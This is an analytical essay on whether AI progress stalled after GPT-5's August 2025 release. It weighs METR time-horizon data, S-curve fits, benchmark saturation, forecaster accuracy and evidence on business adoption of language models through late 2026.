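Developers discover many faults only when cars drive among people. Second Thoughts gives the example of Waymo cars that gathered in a parking lot at night and honked at each other, waking the neighbours. Nobody would have found that fault by testing one car at a time.

The number of miles driven limits how often developers see rare situations. In their first million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars probably never met a situation that comes up once in ten million miles. By June 2026 they would have met it about 27 times. At more than 4 million miles a week, the rate Waymo gave in its safety update at 170 million miles, they would meet it about every two and a half weeks. Simulation and closed tracks can supply extra practice, but mainly for situations that engineers already know about.

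California's ban may therefore make it slower to fix the fault that caused it. The order also covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, but it has to pay a driver for each car, and that driver will usually step in before the car completes a mistake.

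Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, tried to estimate how many more people would die because of such caution. They modelled American road deaths if driverless cars were released once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, and if release waited until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they found across 500 scenarios that early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time, partly because cars already on the road would improve sooner.

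The argument for early release is weaker if an early crash can stop a company from running driverless cars. Uber sold its driverless unit two years after the fatal crash in Tempe. Cruise did not carry the public without a driver after October 2023, so its engineers lost the driving experience that early release is supposed to provide.

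## The release of GPT-5 and the claim that AI progress had stalled

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the new model behind ChatGPT. Many people had expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 seemed only a little better than existing models. Within days, more than 4,000 users signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected the headlines in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in Obsolete. New Scientist wrote that the modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". A report the same month that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots had failed added to the pessimism.

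Waymo needed permission to carry passengers in a new city, but anyone with a ChatGPT account could try GPT-5 at once. Since people could easily test it themselves, a poor reception ought to be fairly good evidence about the product. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because how impressive a model seems also depends on what people compare it with.

### The case that bigger models had stopped paying off

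Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. Over an enormous amount of text, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict the next word.

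Post-training refines the pretrained model. Developers may show it examples of good answers, and may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build o1, the first of its "thinking" or "reasoning" models, and released a preview in September 2024.

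In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text. Sometime after GPT-4, companies found that further increases brought smaller gains. From late 2024 they turned to post-training, which helps mainly with particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it, and thought the industry was now mostly tuning the cars it already had.

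If Newport was right, AI progress could have stalled even as test scores rose, because post-training could raise scores on targeted tasks without improving much else. Gary Marcus, an AI commentator who had predicted a letdown for years, told Newport he did not hear many companies say 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models.

Even some people who expected fast progress saw signs that larger training runs were producing smaller gains. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted that several runs much larger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, had not produced a very large jump. He still thought progress on programming tasks had been somewhat faster in 2025 than before.

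Pretraining has always had diminishing returns, so smaller gains for the same money do not prove that it has reached a technical limit. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's remaining prediction error by a tenth. Each improvement then costs ten times as much as the last, even though the method works as well as it ever did. Companies could therefore turn to cheaper ways of improving models long before pretraining reached a technical limit.

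Other critics pointed to GPT-5's "router", which sets how much computation each question gets. The University of Edinburgh commentary *GPT-5*, published four days after the release, suggested that the router might be an admission that language models could not improve much further. But few ChatGPT users had ever chosen a reasoning model from the menu, and the router gave many people their first experience of one. OpenAI therefore had good reason to build it whether or not its models were still improving.

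### What people compared GPT-5 with

Lovely replied that people were comparing GPT-5 with the wrong models. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3. The first version of ChatGPT, which introduced most of the public to language models, used technology that was nearly a year old, and OpenAI had a far stronger model it had not yet released. When it released GPT-4 a few months later, users saw the results of years of work at once. By 2025, OpenAI and its competitors were releasing better models almost every month, and people compared GPT-5 with the newest of them.

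METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, allows a comparison between OpenAI's numbered models:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The horizon grew 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lovely conceded that the smaller increase suggested a relative slowdown. But GPT-5 took five months less to arrive. On average, the horizon doubled every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so by this measure the pace was slightly faster.

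GPT-5's lead over other recent models was much smaller. In *tdko's Shortform*, forum user tdo (2025) posted METR's time horizon estimates of 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5's horizon was therefore about 25 percent longer than that of Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier. If horizons double every seven months, one month of progress should add only about 10 percent.

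GPT-5 was therefore slightly ahead of the trend, but by too little to mean much. It would have looked unimpressive next to Grok 4 unless progress had suddenly become many times faster. A disappointing reception was likely whether or not progress had slowed, so it should not have changed many people's estimate of how likely a plateau was.

The product name raised expectations too. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, with large gains on some of the hardest mathematics and programming tests. Lovely thought o3 deserved the name GPT-5 more. If OpenAI had called it that, people would probably have seen the August release as a routine update.

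### Tests with no room left

New Scientist's reporter, Alex Wilkins, had based his conclusion partly on test scores. When Lovely asked which tests he meant, Wilkins named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent, GPT-4 scored 86 percent, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-4. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0 percent, GPT-4 scored 67 percent, and GPT-5 scored 93.4 percent.

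Both tests were nearly saturated. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by 42 points on MMLU, but only 14 points remained, so no later model could gain as much. On HumanEval, GPT-5 gained fewer points than GPT-4 had, but it cut the failure rate by four fifths, from GPT-4's 33 percent to 6.6 percent.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contains a similar mistake. It reports that the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025 while spending on research rose nearly fivefold, and treats this as evidence of diminishing returns. But a model that scored 44 percent in 2020 and gained 16.1 points every year would have scored more than 124 percent by 2025, which is impossible.

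The improvement was still visible on newer tests. SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real problems in published software a model can fix. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, fixed 2.8 percent of them, and GPT-5 fixed 65 percent.

These results refute the argument from MMLU but not Newport's. AI companies often advertise their models with SWE-bench Verified scores and train them to do well on such problems, so Newport would also have expected a steep rise on a test like that.

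### How METR estimates a time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, researchers first give experienced people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

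Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which gives a *β* of about 0.81. By this formula, it would complete about 26 percent of tasks that take a person eight hours. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The 25-minute horizon matters more to an employer who needs dependable work.

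The result for any one model is rough, because few tasks are very long. In *How to game the METR plot*, a critic objected that people were drawing large conclusions from just 14 tasks in an important range. METR's first paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed all the tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

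The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But such an error affects all models similarly, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The trend could still be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

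A different criticism gives Newport's argument some support. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

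Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, models passed through most of this easy range. If we leave that range out, the horizon doubled 3.7 times in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 2.2 times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a monthly rate about 30 percent lower. The adjustment is crude, but it shows that METR's figures could not rule out a moderate slowdown before August 2025.

### Progress after August 2025

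All later frontier models had time horizons well above this easy range. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours by the end of 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval was wide because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. It solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

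METR then added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon is about 17 times GPT-5's. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown only about fourfold in the 15 months since GPT-5's release.

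Scores in mathematics also rose quickly. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports a score of 94 percent by September 2026. FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, so the exact gain depends on whether both scores cover the same tiers. At 94 percent, the test can measure little further progress.

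AI also solved problems that no human had solved. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in a plane that had been open since 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. AI also disproved the famous Jacobian conjecture. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao considered the counterexample extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In November AI proved VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI the same month.

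Models trained by reinforcement learning have an advantage in mathematics because a computer can check a proof. Newport could call their gains in mathematics narrow, but proving new theorems goes far beyond the incremental improvement he expected from post-training.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of whether the gains are narrow, because it uses real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

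Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half the projects, but a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI would not get much better for a while.

### Why an S-curve was hard to rule out

Many people who predicted a plateau expected progress to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, speeds up, then levels off. Its growth is steepest at the inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. Before that point the curve looks very much like an exponential. If *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date of the inflection and *k* is the rate of growth, the two curves are:

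exponential = *L* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀))

S-curve = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Dividing the exponential by the S-curve gives 1 + e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). With an initial doubling time of seven months, this ratio changes as follows:

| Time | Exponential divided by S-curve |
|---|---|
| 2 years before inflection | 1.1 |
| 1 year before | 1.3 |
| At inflection | 2.0 |
| 1 year after | 4.3 |
| 2 years after | 11.8 |

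A year before the inflection, the curves differ by 30 percent, much less than the uncertainty in a single time horizon. Even at the inflection, they differ by only a factor of two. A good exponential fit is therefore not enough to conclude that growth will continue.

METR had considered an S-curve and placed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. This would mean growth was already slowing when GPT-5 came out. Their curve also had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential.

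That comparison favours the S-curve because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. They squared the errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. By their measure, a 10 percent error in GPT-5's horizon counts about a hundred times as much as overestimating GPT-3's horizon tenfold. The curve therefore fits the last few models closely, and the early ones barely affect it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair.

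The fitted curve also failed quickly as a forecast. Around June 2025, at the curve's inflection, the best models had horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours. An S-curve has half its growth left at that point, so this one should level off at three to four hours. Opus 4.5 had already passed that level before the paper appeared in February 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached about three times that level the same month.

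Ge and colleagues explained the overall trend by treating a model's ability as the product of its basic ability and the improvement from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They proved that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting. Growth levels off only after the last one passes its inflection point. On this view, the smooth trend depended on a series of separate breakthroughs, and another after reasoning was not guaranteed.

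They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off while METR's kept rising. METR's November results showed no levelling off, so this version of the forecast has also done badly so far. But the results cover only four and a half months after the forecasts diverged, and some of the tasks had changed.

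*METR Time Horizons* gave another reason to expect a slowdown. It attributed the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, and companies could increase spending on that very quickly only while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The paper expected growth of about tenfold a year to slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

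### How forecasters did

If progress had stalled in August 2025, earlier forecasts of rapid improvement should have proved too optimistic. Epoch AI checked forecasts that 421 people had made around the start of 2025, well before GPT-5. Most of the forecasters were junior AI professionals with a strong interest in the subject.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
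|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The only score below the forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, where perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the problems are faulty. The forecasters' largest error was on revenue, which was nearly twice what they expected. Marcus had suggested that models were doing better on tests without becoming much more useful to companies. The revenue result does not fit his claim well, although revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because it also grows when more people start using existing models.

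In October 2026 Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Todd himself had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, about a third of what models had reached by September.

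Some well-known forecasts were too aggressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and then rapidly surpassing humans. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, estimated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised the estimate to roughly 75 percent. Progress was slower than they expected, but it had not come close to stalling.

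Cotra's forecast quickly went out of date. In January 2026, her median prediction for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, she thought this was much too low and expected more than 100 hours. In November, METR reported a time horizon of one working week, which falls between her two predictions.

### Work that no program can grade

Critics can still object that most of these measures favour tasks with clear answers. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, and test designers prefer such tasks for the same reason. Models could therefore improve a lot on tests while making little progress on work that requires judgment.

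Kapoor and Narayanan's group tested this objection in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and the other on how to detect when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The human researchers who had spent months on the same questions then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

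The agents completed all the programming without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed promising ideas, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial data sets. They left more than half their money unspent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

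Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers were also well known for doubting that AI will soon automate research, as they acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They tried to reduce this bias by including people who disagreed with them and publishing the reviews. They used Claude Opus 4.8 for the main experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when they repeated one of the two projects with it, but stronger models have since appeared.

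Other groups got similar results with newer models. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

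These studies show that AI is still poor at some important work, but they don't show how fast it is improving at that work. To measure that, researchers need to repeat the same kind of test on successive models, as Kirgis and colleagues plan to do.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. For September 2026, his estimates were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while an extrapolation of METR's results gave 26.7 hours. The estimate for OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

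Naam's figures are the best evidence here that practical ability has grown more slowly than test scores. But the extrapolation estimates METR horizons from a separate capability index, and errors in that conversion could account for part of the gap. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete with the information given, which would shorten a person's horizon as well as a machine's. The figures also cover only four months at one company, a short period for estimating a trend.

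The Remote Labor Index uses projects that produce designs, videos and other work that people have to judge. Scores on it have risen steeply, which shows that progress has not been limited to tasks a program can grade. But freelance clients usually describe what they want, so the index mostly doesn't test whether AI can decide which question is worth pursuing, as researchers have to. The evidence supports Newport's view that progress has been uneven, but not his expectation that large leaps had ended.

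### Models the public has not seen

Another limitation of all these tests is that outsiders can usually test only models that companies have released. In November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. Outsiders cannot check how much stronger these models are, and companies have an interest in seeming to be ahead. But an unreleased model did disprove the unit distance conjecture.

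A constant delay before release makes public models look weaker than the companies' newest ones, but it doesn't change how fast they improve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model from six months ago has a little under a third of the current horizon. A growing delay would also make progress look slower. If companies held models for three months at the start of a year and nine months at the end, the public would see only six months of progress that year, even if the technology had improved at a steady rate.

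A slowdown in public releases could therefore result from safety concerns rather than technical limits. Only someone independent with access to the internal models can tell which, and Anthropic gave METR such access in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so other researchers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

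## Business use of language models in 2025 and 2026

On 18 August 2025, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Fortune reported that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. A pilot is a small trial a company runs before deciding whether to use a product widely. The figure in the Fortune article, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), came from NANDA, an MIT project that develops software for networks of AI agents. Technology shares fell the next day, and people who think AI is overrated have quoted the number since.

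### Where the 95 percent came from

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects for the NANDA report, *The GenAI Divide*. They also interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They asked separately about general chatbots such as ChatGPT and about custom tools, which a firm builds or buys for one task.

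| Stage reached | General chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% of firms | 60% of firms |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Only 5 percent of firms had a successful custom tool, but the other 95 percent includes the 80 percent that had never run a pilot of one. Of the 20 percent that had, a quarter succeeded. Among firms that ran a pilot of a general chatbot, four fifths succeeded.

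The report also uses the 5 percent figure for three different things: the share of organisations that get any return from generative AI, the share of pilots that earn millions, and the share of custom tools that reach production. The chart supports only the narrower claim that 5 percent of firms had a custom tool they considered successful.

The definition of success varies too. Under the chart, a tool is successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. The researchers measured financial returns six months after the pilot, but large firms took nine months or more to move from pilot to full use, so some pilots may have counted as failures only because they were unfinished. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short.

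The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) set out these and other problems in an episode recorded in February 2026. Fortune had described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, roughly two to three times the report's actual sample. When the story spread, readers had to fill in a request form to get the report. All four researchers were developing or selling AI agents, which the report recommends as the solution, and it includes NANDA's own software in that recommendation. Corrections have been slow to spread, and in August 2026 *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) still gave the 95 percent figure and Fortune's sample.

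Wiblin estimates that the 5 percent represents two or three companies out of 52. If it was three, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 percent. The corrected success rate is even less certain, because three successes among ten pilots would be consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent. The chart does show that a quarter of pilots succeeded, but that figure is a poor estimate for business in general.

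Wiblin also overstates how hard it was for a project to count as a success. He calls the standard extremely high and speaks of projects turning a profit, but under the chart's definition a user's remark about productivity was enough.

### The sell-off of 19 August 2025

The Nasdaq index closed 1.4 percent lower on 19 August. Nvidia lost 3.5 percent and the software company Palantir 9.4 percent, according to Fortune's *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (2025). UBS's *What tech pressure says about the AI trade* links only some of the fall to the NANDA report. Nearly 70 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 index rose that day, as investors moved money from technology into safer industries.

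Investors had also just heard OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talk about an AI bubble. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, pointed out that Altman meant private start-ups, not the public companies whose shares fell. Kahn thought investors were looking for reasons to sell. In 2023 the consulting firm Capgemini had found that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and the stock market had not reacted.

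The Capgemini figure shows that most pilots were already failing in 2023, and models still improved greatly over the next two years, so a high failure rate is weak evidence that progress has stopped. NANDA also finished its research in June, before GPT-5 came out, so the failures it found could not show whether the new model was better.

### What a count of adopters measures

Published estimates of how many businesses use AI differ greatly, mainly because they measure different things. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) compared three American surveys from November and December 2025.

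| What the survey counted | Result | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | Businesses, in a Census Bureau survey |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% | Workers |
| Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% | Workers |
| Share of the workforce at firms that use language models | 54% | Executives |
| Share of the workforce at firms that use any AI | 78% | Executives |

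The Census Bureau gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. The survey of executives weights each firm by the number of people it employs. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If all of these large firms used AI and no others did, the Census Bureau's method would put adoption at 0.9 percent and the executive survey's method would put it at 56 percent.

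Weighting by employment explains only part of the difference. It raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18 percent to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), but that is still far below the executives' 78 percent. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think only of substantial uses, while senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

The 78 percent figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of workers with access to AI at work, because it includes people who never use AI themselves but whose employer uses it in another department.

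The number of people who use AI doesn't show how much they use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI, and more than two thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

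The number of users and the amount each one uses can also change separately. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that the number of ChatGPT users roughly tripled during 2024, while the share who paid fell slightly. But the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed for each user may have grown as much as 20-fold in about a year, so the share of paying users alone would have given the misleading impression that the product was losing its appeal.

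The finance company Ramp uses card transactions and bills to count how many of its business customers pay for AI, so it misses AI use that employers don't pay for. In the NANDA survey, only 40 percent of firms had bought a subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI accounts for their jobs. Epoch AI suspects that Ramp's customers take up new technology earlier than other firms.

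### From the pause of 2025 to November 2026

Ramp's measure of AI adoption among businesses stopped rising in May 2025, at 41 percent, after ten months of growth. In *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, Mousicos (2025) saw this as a possible sign of frustration among businesses and suggested that AI's abilities might not yet match the excitement. But a firm that doubles its spending still counts as one firm, so Ramp's measure can stay flat while sales grow quickly. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose more than sixfold that year.

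The Census figures gave only weak support for the pause. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart in which AI use among firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Each figure was an average of six surveys. Judging by Allen's figures for late 2025, only about 440 firms of that size answer each survey, so the average can easily be wrong by more than a point in either direction. Chance alone would often produce a fall only slightly smaller than two points.

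Use then grew, but the question changed twice, which makes the growth harder to follow. The percentages below for the old question come from Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, and those for the newer questions come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Survey period | What the Census Bureau asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | 4.6% |
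| September 2025 | The same | 10% |
| To 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| To 5 April 2026 | The same | 19.8% |
| To 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| To 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| To 1 November 2026 | The same | 25.0% |

The jump from 10 to 17.3 percent in late 2025 came mostly from the broader question. A firm that used AI only to write advertisements could now answer yes. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on the form because of a presidential order. The Bureau explains there that this is the new name for AI, and the change seems to have had little effect on the answers.

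The share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points between November 2025 and early October 2026, a period in which the survey question did not change. Among large firms, it rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October. The pause in mid-2025 was therefore short, and people who took it for the end of growth were wrong about both adoption and the technology.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 57 percent of firms using AI did so in only one to three areas of their business, most often sales and marketing. Only about 10 percent of the firms they contacted replied, so the results could be misleading if firms that use AI were either more likely or less likely to reply than other firms.

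Adoption also responds slowly to new models because firms plan months ahead. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. According to TechInformed, just over 20 percent expected to in the last quarter of 2025, and about 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Firms' forecasts were poor in 2023 but have since become accurate. If most firms follow plans they made half a year earlier, adoption in any one month partly depends on what managers thought of older models.

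### Paying for reorganisation before the gains appear

Productivity can fall when a firm adopts a useful technology, because staff have to spend time reorganising the work. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each handle 100 orders a month, and 10 of them stop handling orders for a year to redesign the process around AI. The other 90 handle 9,000 orders a month, so output per employee falls by 10 percent. The next year all 100 handle orders again, and each can handle 120 a month with the new process, 20 percent more than before the redesign.

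Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because the line on a graph dips before it rises. Part of the dip is a measurement problem. Accountants record the wages of the 10 people as a cost, but they don't record the redesigned process as an asset. Someone who checked the first-year productivity figures would conclude that AI had made the company less productive.

Some evidence fits the early part of a J-curve. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. Peck reported in *AI's anti-change agents* (November 2026) that at many companies, individual workers said they had become more productive but the company as a whole saw no result.

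One reason is that speeding up a single step may not speed up the whole job much. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that AI had made it faster to write code but not to decide what to do with it. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI halves that, the project takes 15 percent less time. The company has to reorganise the other 70 percent to gain more.

But we would also see no effect on productivity if the tools were of little use. The J-curve predicts a fall in productivity followed by a rise, while most executives reported no change. Their hopes for the next three years are weak evidence, since they may have reasons to sound optimistic. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, argues that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to large American companies outside the technology industry. In his data, revenue per worker and profit margins are flat at S&P 500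 companies other than the seven biggest technology firms.

Slok's figures do not refute the J-curve either, since electric motors took decades to raise productivity in factories. The theory is hard to test with economy-wide figures because a supporter can always say that the gains will come later. It would be more convincing if firms that reorganised their work outperformed similar firms that bought the same tools and changed nothing else. There are hints of this. Kahn says that start-ups, which have fewer old routines to replace, were more likely to profit from AI, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms used it more. But productive firms may be better managed, in which case they would have done well without AI.

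A firm that adopts language models has to pay to reorganise whether or not the models are still improving, so poor financial results in the meantime are weak evidence that the models have stopped improving.

### Why fast progress can delay adoption

A firm may put off buying a system because it expects a much better one soon. Take an invented case in which installing an AI system costs $1 million, mainly for connecting it to the firm's data and retraining staff. The firm looks five years ahead and discounts future income by 10 percent a year. Today's system would earn $0.3 million at the end of each year, so its net value in millions of dollars is:

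install now = −1 + 0.3/1.1 + 0.3/1.1² + 0.3/1.1³ + 0.3/1.1⁴ + 0.3/1.1⁵ = 0.14

The system is worth buying. But suppose one that earns $0.6 million a year will be available in a year for the same price. The firm would pay later and have only four years of income:

wait a year = −1/1.1 + 0.6/1.1² + 0.6/1.1³ + 0.6/1.1⁴ + 0.6/1.1⁵ = 0.82

Waiting is worth $0.68 million more than installing now, although today's system would make a profit. If no better system is coming, the firm should install now, because waiting a year for the same system would leave too little time to recover the cost, and the firm would lose about $0.04 million.

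Installing today's system and replacing it a year later doesn't help either. The replacement would cost another $1 million and add $0.3 million a year for four years, worth only $0.95 million at that point. A firm that buys now will therefore keep the weaker system.

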